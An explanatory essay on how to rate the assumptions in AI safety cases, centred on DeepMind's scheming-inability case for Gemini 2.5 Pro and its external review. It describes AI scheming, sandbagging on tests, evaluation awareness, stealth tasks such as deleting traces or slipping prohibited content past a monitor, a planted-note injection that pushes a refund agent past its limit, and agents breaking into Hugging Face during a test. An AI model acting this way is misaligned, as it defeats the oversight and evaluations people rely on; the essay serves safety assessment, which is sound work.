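# Rating how well the assumptions in AI safety cases are supported, and by whom

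## What an AI safety case is and where its assumptions lie

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Nuclear, aerospace and automotive engineers have relied on safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting them to the most capable AI models. Every safety case depends on assumptions it doesn't prove, for instance that a test measures the ability in question, or that staff would notice a misbehaving model in time. The support for these assumptions ranges from good to almost none, and a reader who learns only that a company accepted its own case cannot tell which ones are well supported. That is why the support for each assumption should be rated separately, and why it matters who did the rating.

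Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, engineers began in the 1970s to ask for an explicit argument explaining how the design and the checks on it make the system safe, and in the 1990s they gave that argument a fixed structure.

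### Claims, arguments and evidence

One common form of that structure is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London firm Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as a test result, a log or an inspection record. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support. A CAE diagram is a tree, with the top-level claim, usually that the system is safe enough, at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

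Most of the trouble lies in the steps from smaller claims to larger ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a company that tests its software with random inputs and wants to claim that its testing process is sound. It supports this with three smaller claims: the oracle (the method for judging whether each output is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software being tested is the software that customers will run. All three could be true and the conclusion still false, because something else might spoil the tests. The company therefore needs a further claim that nothing else threatens the testing process, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side condition or side claim, and others call a side-warrant. Without it, the smaller claims suggest the larger one but don't entail it. Where engineers cannot yet supply the side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby propose writing "something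 missing here" in its place so that nobody forgets the gap.

A step from evidence to a claim needs a warrant too. Suppose the company argues that its oracle is sound because engineers checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the software. However thorough the check was, it supports the claim for the new version only where the requirements have stayed the same. AI safety cases contain a step of this kind wherever they use a test score as a proxy for an ability.

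An assumption is a claim that the argument relies on and that the case takes as given or supports only in part. Authors sometimes state their assumptions. Rushby (2024), summarizing the method written with Bloomfield, allows a claim in the tree to be labelled "assumption". Often the assumptions are unstated, and a reviewer has to find them by asking what else would have to be true for the argument to hold. An assumption is load-bearing if the top-level claim would fail without it.

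A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an undercutting defeater, which shows that the evidence is insufficient or too loosely connected to the claim (for example, the oracle was checked on last year's software), from a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. The people who write a case can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument. They can also examine the doubt and knowingly accept it, which makes it a residual doubt. A doubt that someone has recorded but not dealt with is still an open defeater.

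### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini, when used inside the company, could not do severe harm even if it had such aims. It did not try to show that Gemini has no such aims, which would be much harder.

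Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, went through this argument node by node as outside reviewers, using Bloomfield and Rushby's method. It has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model (one with unintended aims) would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini lacks at least one of the two. Write H for "the model causes severe harm", S for the stealth and A for the awareness:

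- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore not H.

The logic is valid. Taken together, the branches also contain two shorter arguments, each sufficient alone. In the table, they appear as the stealth argument (harm requires stealth, which Gemini lacks) and the awareness argument (harm requires awareness, which Gemini also lacks).

DeepMind supports the first branch with reasoning and the second with tests. To set the bar for stealth, DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those employees. It cites expert consensus for the awareness bar. The tests are proxy tasks. Some require the model to conceal something or evade a monitor, and others check whether it discovers and exploits facts about the setting it runs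 in. Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks.

The assumptions below come from the reviewers' analysis. The last column applies the definition of load-bearing to each of them.

| Assumption | Stated or implied | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm could come only through scheming | Implied: the paper's text keeps to scheming, the top-level claim has no such limit | Yes, unless oversight stops every other kind |
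| Employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | Stated | Yes, for the claim as worded |
| DeepMind will oversee AI at least as closely as employees | Stated | Yes, for the claim as worded |
| AI resembles employees in the respects that make oversight work | Implied by the comparison | Yes, for the claim as worded |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Stated | For the awareness argument only |
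| A model that does badly on the proxy tasks lacks the ability in real use | Stated, separately for each ability | Yes, if it fails for both abilities |
| Gemini's scores show the most it can do | Implied, though DeepMind lists reasons to doubt it | Yes |
| The model under test matches the system in use, with its tools and memory | Implied | Yes |
| The conclusion extends to immediate successors for four months | Stated | For later models only |

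The reviewers call the oversight assumption load-bearing, and they are right about the top-level claim as DeepMind worded it. That claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. As Barrett and colleagues understand it, DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, believing that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. Oversight is then the only safeguard against harm that involves no scheming, such as a mistake in code that nobody catches. The awareness argument, read strictly, could survive without the oversight assumption. If employees under ordinary oversight can in fact do severe harm, a model may need much less stealth than DeepMind supposed, but a scheming model might still need awareness.

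The reviewers also found little support for it. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" at this point, but they could find only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees. They countered with two accidents in which a single accepted change caused the damage and nobody had hidden anything. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at two billion dollars or more. On 1 August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars.

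The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to the claim as DeepMind stated it. Knight Capital is weaker evidence than the reviewers suggest, because its loss falls short of their own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind never defined the term, and the reviewers set the threshold at a billion dollars, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's comparison concerned deliberate sabotage. They show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, but not how much concealment a saboteur would need to get such a change accepted.

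The awareness requirement has a similar problem. DeepMind cites two works for it, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Richard Ngo and colleagues. Both support the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme, but neither establishes that "basic" awareness is the minimum. Ngo and colleagues also describe failures that need no awareness, such as a model that learns to exploit flaws in its reward signal. The reviewers add that a model might not have to work out its circumstances, since the company's prompts, documents and credentials could supply the information. They recommend dropping the "or" from the second branch, so that DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities.

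Two of the implied assumptions would undermine both arguments if they were false. One is that Gemini did not deliberately underperform on the tests (sandbagging), which it might do if it recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). If it did, its scores would be weak evidence of its stealth or its awareness. The other is that the test results apply to the model employees use. DeepMind mostly tested the bare model, while employees use one connected to tools, stored memory and other software, which can add abilities that the bare model did not show. The side-warrants are also missing. DeepMind claims that its proxy tasks reflect the stealth needed in the real world and attaches the tests directly to that claim, without arguing why the tests establish it. The reviewers judged that the results only weakly support the wider claims about what Gemini could do in use.

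DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list, including sandbagging, the speed at which AI acts, and commercial pressure towards lighter oversight. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. But it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so they remain open defeaters and do not yet count as residual doubts.

### How developers use safety cases in 2026

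Gemini's published documentation cites this case, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had informed DeepMind's decision to deploy the model or was a piece of research. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It now publishes risk reports, which work much like safety cases and argue that its models pose a given level of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of these reports in October 2025 and another, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

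After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The post said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the firm requirement was for something less. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the guidelines cover this kind of training but not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

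Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that the AI field has borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and stays in use until the system is retired. Engineers first list the hazards, then reduce them, then record which risks remain and who accepted them. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing dangerous. The York group objects that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are one check among many. They also found an AI safety case template in which a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett's team found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

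The sharpest criticism from Feakins and colleagues is that papers recommending safety cases for AI appeal to the record of safety cases in dangerous industries, and this appeal fails if the methods behind that record do not carry over. That seems correct, though it leaves open how much can carry over. Lee and colleagues observe that traditional cases depend on a fixed specification and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and the model may change with every update. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to be hard to apply to AI. Their complaint about timing is more convincing, since nothing about AI prevents a developer from starting the argument earlier. OpenAI's guidelines for training are a step in that direction.

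### Two meanings of independence

Reviewers of safety cases use the word "independence" for two things. Pieces of evidence are independent to the extent that they could not all mislead for the same reason. Gemini's stealth and awareness scores, for example, are not fully independent, because sandbagging would distort both. The people who produce or judge the evidence are independent to the extent that they are free of the developer's control, money and interests. A DeepMind employee who grades DeepMind's tests is not independent in this sense, however honest the grading. A case can have either kind of independence without the other. An outside team with no ties to Google could accept both sets of scores and be wrong about both, and a developer's own staff could collect evidence of several unrelated kinds.

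## Binary verdicts and graded ratings compared

In a binary verdict, a reviewer accepts or rejects a safety case, or marks a single claim as established or not. A graded rating uses a scale with more than two levels, either words such as "weak" and "strong" or numbers between 0 and 1. The verdict is for whoever has to act on the case, such as the executive who approves a release and is accountable for it. Engineers planning more tests, or outsiders deciding how far to trust the company, need the graded rating because it tells them how strong the support is and where it is weak.

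AI safety cases usually end in a claim that is either true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that readers of the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" still have to ask how confident to be in it. They compare the problem to weather forecasting. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and one in twenty of her past forecasts of sunshine was wrong, she can be 95% confident in the forecast. That figure describes how reliable her forecasting is, which is separate from what she predicts about the weather. In the same way, 95% confidence in the claim about cyber risk means a 5% chance that the argument has led its readers to believe something false, not a 5% chance of a cyberattack.

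### The binary test in Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of safety case, an argument must pass a yes-or-no test of soundness before anyone measures confidence in it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes what an assessor checks. Each step must deliver exactly the claim that the step above it needs, and the smaller claims, with their side claims, should entail the larger ones wherever possible. No defeater may still be open. Human assessors must also attest that the justification for every step is satisfactory, that the evidence at the bottom of the argument is weighty enough, and that the residual doubts are negligible.

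This test rests on a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility, which requires assessors to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The standard can't demand certainty. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that to prove a system harmless, engineers would have to consider every circumstance it will meet and everything that could go wrong, and they have limited time and money. An indefeasible case may therefore still contain residual doubts. A case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has thought of, or if a known doubt has not been dealt with. By this standard, DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro fails regardless of the test scores, because DeepMind listed reasons to doubt it and left them open.

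The argument for asking about soundness first is that high confidence in individual claims cannot make up for a gap in the reasoning. A company might be 99% sure of each of its smaller claims and still have left out the side claim that connects them to the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that came with each method and got implausible results from all twelve. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods used one number to represent both whether the argument holds and how strongly it holds. They think that separating the two should remove much of the problem, but in 2022 they had not yet tested their own method on the same examples.

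In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) have since applied Assurance 2.0 to a fictional robotics company that must decide whether an AI coding agent may write software for robots working alongside people. They ask that the company's argument be valid, sound and indefeasible, and also that it support the top-level claim "with sufficient confidence". Confidence is a matter of degree, so even people who use the yes-or-no test do not decide by it alone.

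The test itself also involves a matter of degree, because evidence passes when its weight crosses a threshold that someone has to choose. If the assessors lower the threshold and the engineers then supply weaker evidence, the case is still sound, but it deserves less confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, writing that soundness "lacks gradation", and illustrate it with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. For more critical software, engineers have to trace the code to detailed requirements and trace those to the general ones, while for less critical software they may trace the code directly to the general requirements. Both arguments can be sound, but the one that includes the detailed requirements is more convincing because its steps are shorter, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show this difference.

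### What grades add

Rushby concludes that assumptions work much like any other supporting claim, so a doubt about one load-bearing assumption is a doubt about the conclusion.

Two imaginary safety cases each rest on five assumptions, all of which must hold. The assumptions are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes no other more likely to fail, so the probability that all five hold is the product of their individual probabilities. The company will deploy only if that product is at least 0.90.

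| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the assumptions | Five at 0.95 | Four at 0.999, one at 0.80 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Verdict with a bar of 0.90 | Fail | Fail |
| Product if one weakest assumption rises to 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The verdicts are identical, but the two developers have very different amounts of work ahead. B has one weak assumption, and a study that raised it to just 0.91 would be enough for the case to pass. Complete certainty about any one of A's assumptions would still give only 0.81, and four of the five would have to rise to 0.99 before the case passed. It may be easier to rebuild A's argument so that it needs fewer assumptions.

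A single overall grade would have hidden this too, since 0.77 and 0.80 are nearly the same. The useful information is in the individual assumptions' ratings. Real assumptions are seldom independent, and other rules for combining ratings would give different totals, but under any sensible rule, B's assumption rated 0.80 is the place to start.

In their study of the claim about cyber risk, Barrett and colleagues found that even a seven-part fragment of the argument needed about 99.3% confidence in each part for the whole to reach 95%. They doubted that anyone could be so sure of judgements about future events, but still thought the exercise worthwhile because it helps a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. They rank defeaters by how far each would lower confidence in the top-level claim, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work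 it would take to settle. The amount of work matters in case B. If testing the weak assumption would take two years, the developer might do better to change the system so that the case no longer depends on that assumption.

### Ratings with three or four values

Some schemes stop short of numbers. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, let a claim be true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

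- **Direction:** the evidence points one way, there is enough of it, and someone has actively looked for evidence against the claim.
- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial, and someone has looked for hidden assumptions.
- **Source:** the people who supplied the evidence are trusted and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified it.
- **Method:** the methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have found them suitable.

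The source criterion would affect most AI safety cases. DeepMind tested Gemini itself, so its results would not count as strong knowledge until a trusted party with no stake in the outcome had checked them.

If the knowledge is weak, the assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect its failure in time to respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. For example, a developer could reasonably assume that a model runs only with the tools used in testing if the developer's software blocks all others. But the developer could not reasonably assume that the model isn't sandbagging without a reliable way to detect it.

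Hafver and colleagues then work upwards through the argument. Each step has supporting claims and a side claim that gives the justification. If the side claim is true, the conclusion takes the value the supporting claims give it. If the side claim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of equipment. Its makers want to claim that it does as well as an expert inspecting the equipment in person. In tests, it finds as many cracks as experts do when both look at the same photographs, and Hafver and colleagues take this knowledge to be strong. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. Nobody has settled whether they do, so the top-level claim is uncertain despite the good test results.

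The same rule works well for DeepMind's stealth argument. The step from "Gemini lacks stealth" to "Gemini cannot do severe harm" depends on the comparison with employees under ordinary oversight, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that this comparison, as DeepMind worded it, is false. The conclusion then becomes uncertain rather than false, because a bad reason for thinking a model is harmless is not evidence that it is dangerous.

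However, a three-valued scheme hides small doubts. If an assessor counts an assumption as true at 0.95, all five of case A's assumptions count as true and so does its conclusion, although the chance that at least one assumption fails is 23%. The soundness test would hide these doubts too if assessors checked only whether each step clears its threshold. The three-valued scheme also doesn't rank the claims it marks uncertain. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, so the assessor should keep refining it until none remains. They had not tried this on a real case, and the refining might never end for AI models, where experts disagree about so much.

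Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes four statuses for each claim about an AI system:

- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the versions, users, period and conditions that it covers.
- **Refuted:** evidence shows that the system violates a required condition.
- **Unresolved:** some crucial evidence is missing or inadequate.
- **Not applicable:** a documented reason explains why the claim does not apply.

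The method also records how independent the source of the evidence is. Srivastava, an independent researcher, demonstrates it on an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds, but has not tested it on a real system.

In the example, the developer claims that instructions planted in a note cannot make the agent override the refund policy. Testers plant a note telling the agent to pay a refund above its limit, and the agent tries to do so in 3 of 20 trials, so the claim is refuted. The developer also claims that a check on the server, outside the model, blocks refunds above the limit whatever the model does. Testers force 25 attempts at such refunds, and none goes through. This claim is still unresolved, because the developer had decided before the test that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate must be 0.10 or lower, and with no failures in 25 trials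 it is 0.137. The developer then adds a separate authorization service, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts, none of which goes through. The upper end falls to 0.060, and the claim is supported.

"Unresolved" should not be read as "safe", even when the record so far is perfect. A check that failed one time in ten would still complete 25 trials without a failure about 7% of the time, and 60 trials about 0.2% of the time. R-BED therefore forbids full deployment while an unresolved claim bears on a severe or irreversible harm. The rule also matters for incentives, because if unresolved claims counted as safe, a developer could clear a claim by never testing it.

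The threshold has to be set before the test, because otherwise a developer could choose it to fit the result. A developer who already had the figure of 0.137 could announce that anything below 0.15 was acceptable and report the claim as supported. Srivastava wants the threshold to be based on how much risk is tolerable. A strict threshold can require many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

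The statistical method also needs to be chosen in advance, and R-BED is inconsistent about which one it uses. Srivastava states that 29 clean trials are enough for a threshold of 0.10, which is correct for a bound that puts all of the 5% error on one side. The refund example uses an interval that splits the error between two sides, which would require 36. A developer with 30 clean trials could therefore report the claim as supported or unresolved, depending on the method.

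### Objections to grading

A developer has more options than releasing a model or not, so a case can need more than a yes or a no. R-BED has five options: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, fix and retest, or stop. The refund agent gets a restricted pilot covering 5% of support tickets for 30 days, because one prohibition is still unresolved but tested checks outside the model block the most worrying routes to harm. A "no" would have put this agent in the same class as one with no checks.

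A rejection is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the case is insufficient to tell. An unsafe system has to change, while an insufficient case may only need better evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a written "sentencing statement" in which they judge the system adequately safe, judge it unsafe, or find the case insufficient. The objection is right that somebody must eventually set a threshold, and grades do not determine where it should be. Car and aircraft engineers have standards that match the amount of assurance to the risk. As Barrett and colleagues note, no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

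Critics can also object that a grade lets a fatal flaw pass as a low mark, and some scales do carry this risk. Suppose an argument needs all five of its assumptions, and four score 0.999 while the fifth is false and scores 0. The average is 0.80, which looks respectable even though the argument has failed. Multiplying the scores correctly gives 0. But if a cautious reviewer gives the false assumption 0.30, to allow for some doubt about the counterexample, the flaw looks like a lack of evidence.

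A rating scheme should treat some failures as disqualifying instead of grading them. R-BED rules out full deployment if any material claim is refuted, however strong the others are. Bloomfield and Rushby sort leftover doubts by the risk they pose. The developer must remove or reduce any significant doubt. Minor doubts may remain, but assessors have to consider their combined effect. Negligible doubts are too slight to be a concern even in large numbers. Under rules like these, a low grade can reduce confidence in an argument that has passed the basic test, but a high grade cannot make up for failing it.

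Clarissa, the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, can undo this protection because it lets an assessor leave the confidence in a challenged claim unchanged, set it to zero, or choose something in between. Leaving it unchanged is useful for examining the rest of the case, but an executive who saw only the resulting number would not know that a defeater was open. Any published rating should therefore come with a list of open defeaters.

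The most serious objection to numerical ratings is that they imply a precision nobody has. No one can measure whether confidence in an assumption about scheming is 0.95 or 0.98. Hafver and colleagues mention that their three values could be turned into probabilities but advise against it for this reason. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree, writing that different assessors give different numbers and that the totals have little value in themselves. They use the numbers to compare parts of a case and to colour a diagram so that weak areas stand out.

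Rough numbers are good enough for that purpose. If B's weak assumption is rated anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90, the case still fails and that assumption is still the one to work on. The pass-or-fail result is much more sensitive to small errors. If A's five assumptions are each rated 0.98 instead of 0.95, their product is just over 0.90 and the case passes. Nobody could detect an error that small, but it would reverse the verdict on A, so false precision does more harm to a verdict calculated from the numbers than to the ratings themselves. Assessors who cannot defend even a rough number can use words instead, or mark the claim as unresolved and say what evidence would settle it.

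## How evaluators weigh the evidence for one claim

A test can be accurate and carefully run but still give a claim little support. Strength of support is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A result that is equally likely either way gives no support. Philosophers study this relation in confirmation theory and have proposed many ways to measure it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use these measures at the bottom of a safety case, where a test result or a log is used to support the first claim. No measurement can prove a claim about how a system behaves in general, so assessors have to weigh the evidence at this point.

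### The likelihood ratio and related measures

Suppose evaluators give a model a task in which it has to hide something from a monitor, and the model fails. They want to claim that it lacks the ability to hide things, and they need two estimates. One is the chance of failure if the model lacks the ability, say 0.9, since even a model without it may get lucky. The other is the chance of failure if the model has the ability, say 0.3, since a capable model may misread the task or run out of time. Write e for the evidence and c for the claim, so that P(e | c) is 0.9 and P(e | not c) is 0.3. Three common measures combine the two numbers:

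- The likelihood ratio is P(e | c) / P(e | not c) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.
- The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of that, ln 3, or about 1.10.
- The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is the difference of the two probabilities over their sum: (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Now suppose the evaluators use the same failure to support a broader claim, that the model lacks the ability in everyday use, where it has tools, a memory and more time. A model with the ability could still fail the test often, because the test withheld those resources. If the chance that such a model fails is 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.29, its logarithm to 0.25 and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure to 0.125, although the test and its result are unchanged. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue for this reason that evidence can only be judged sufficient for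 a specific, explicit claim, and not by checking it against a general list of good kinds of evidence.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless. The logarithm of the ratio is then zero, and, as *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) explains, it is positive when the evidence confirms the hypothesis. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is also zero for worthless evidence and negative for counterevidence, but it always lies between −1 and 1. It equals the likelihood ratio minus one, divided by the ratio plus one, so it ranks evidence in the same order as the ratio does, but it makes differences between very strong pieces of evidence hard to see. Ratios of 99 and 999 become 0.98 and 0.998, while their natural logarithms are 4.6 and 6.9.

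Passing a test for a dangerous ability is usually more informative than failing one, because a model can fail for many reasons but seldom succeeds without the ability. In the same example, if the model had succeeded at hiding, the two probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.7, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure would have been −0.75. That success would have counted against the narrow claim more heavily than the failure counts for it. Safety cases that argue from a model's inability therefore rely on the less informative kind of result.

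Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is zero. A company offers test results for its software but provides no evidence about the quality of the requirements or of the oracle that checks its outputs. An oracle that accepts anything would pass good and bad software alike, so the results have no value until the company supplies that evidence.

Other measures depend on how confident the assessor already was. In their study of a safety case about cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Ellery Eells's measure, P(c | e) − P(c), which is the rise in confidence after seeing the evidence. The table applies it to the two claims above, assuming three levels of confidence before the test.

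| Confidence before the test | After, with a ratio of 3 | Rise | After, with a ratio of 1.29 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Eells's measure gives the same figure, 0.06, for the stronger result when the assessor was already 90% confident and for the weaker result when the assessor was undecided. The measure is useful for deciding whether another test is worth the money, but it is less suitable for a published rating, because two assessors who agree completely about the test would report different figures if they started with different opinions. The likelihood ratio and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure avoid this problem, at least when the two probabilities they use do not depend on the assessor's prior opinions.

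### Where the probabilities come from

Assessors usually find it easier to estimate how likely a result is if a model has an ability than how likely the ability is given the result. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is because people think of a property as causing the evidence for it. For example, an evaluator can imagine a model that is good at hiding things and estimate how often it would fail a given task.

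Evaluators can sometimes use human performance to estimate how likely a model is to fail at concealment. If people known to be good at concealment attempt the same task and fail 30% of the time, then 0.3 is a reasonable first estimate for a model with the same ability. DeepMind compared Gemini with people but admitted that its human results were few and noisy. A model may also fail for reasons that would not affect a person.

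Evaluators can add a control task that needs the same planning and tools but no concealment. If the model completes it, poor planning becomes a less likely explanation for its failure on the task that requires concealment. If the chance that a capable model would fail drops from 0.3 to 0.1 as a result, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 9 and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure from 0.5 to 0.8. Evaluators can use these measures to design tests, and rough numbers are enough to identify where a control would help most.

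"The model has the ability" can describe several different situations. The model may have the ability and try its best, or have it and deliberately underperform. Monney (2013), in *From Likelihood to Plausibility*, explains that the likelihood ratio works well for comparing two simple hypotheses, each of which fixes how probable every result is. It doesn't apply directly to a composite hypothesis, which covers several possibilities under which the same result can have different probabilities.

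Sandbagging shows how much this matters. Suppose that a capable model would fail the hiding task 30% of the time if it tried, and 95% of the time if it was sandbagging. The overall chance that a capable model fails then depends on how likely such a model is to sandbag:

| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Chance that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
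| 0 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

Nobody knows the figure in the first column, and the hiding task can't measure it. An assessor who reports a likelihood ratio of 3 has in effect assumed this figure is zero. If a capable model were certain to sandbag, a failure would count slightly against the claim, because such a model would fail slightly more often than one that lacked the ability.

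Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* generalizes the likelihood ratio to several competing hypotheses by dividing each hypothesis's probability of producing the result by the sum for all of them. Applied to the hiding task, this gives 0.42 to "lacks the ability", 0.14 to "has it and tries" and 0.44 to "has it and sandbags". The failure is good evidence against a capable model that tries, but almost no help in telling an incapable model from one that sandbags. Monney's solution uses the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence to compare how plausible each hypothesis remains after the observation, even when a hypothesis is composite. Both methods still need a test that would come out differently if the model were sandbagging, but listing the hypotheses separately at least shows that need, which a single ratio does not.

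### How reviewers rated the tests of Gemini

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to a published AI safety case. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's test results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered with one of five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true, so a claim with weak confirmation might still be very likely for other reasons.

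The evaluators asked whether the test represents the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on it, and whether the result applies to the model in real use. The table lists each claim next to the question it mainly concerns.

| Claim | Question | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Does the test represent the ability? | Moderate |
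| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Did the model do badly? | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the stealth of the most capable humans | Does the result carry over? | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Does the test represent the ability? | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Did the model do badly? | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Does the result carry over? | Weak |

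The claim "Gemini fails the awareness tasks" gets only moderate confirmation, even though DeepMind watched Gemini fail them. The rating makes sense if the claim is about what Gemini would do reliably, and not only about what it did in these tests. The reviewers were asking whether the results robustly show poor performance. They noted that DeepMind had set the pass mark for awareness arbitrarily, and that better software around the model might have drawn out more of its ability.

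The reviewers found two of the five stealth tasks informative. In one, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, act on it, and then alter or delete the traces. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor misses it. A model with excellent stealth should have done much better on both than Gemini did. A third task tests whether the model can break rules strategically over a long series of steps, but a model that is bad at planning or exploring would also fail it. The last two involve influencing human decisions and exploiting patterns in oversight, but the results could easily reflect the model's persuasiveness or speed, weak oversight, or time pressure on the users.

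The awareness tasks overlapped heavily with one another and, more basically, covered too little of what DeepMind means by situational awareness. DeepMind's account has three parts: knowing facts about language models and the setting they run in, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking out new information. Most of the tasks tested only whether the model would notice a restriction on its work and remove it. They also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up from its memory or earlier conversations. And because they recorded only what the model did, a model that understood its situation perfectly and chose to leave the restriction alone would get the same score as one that understood nothing.

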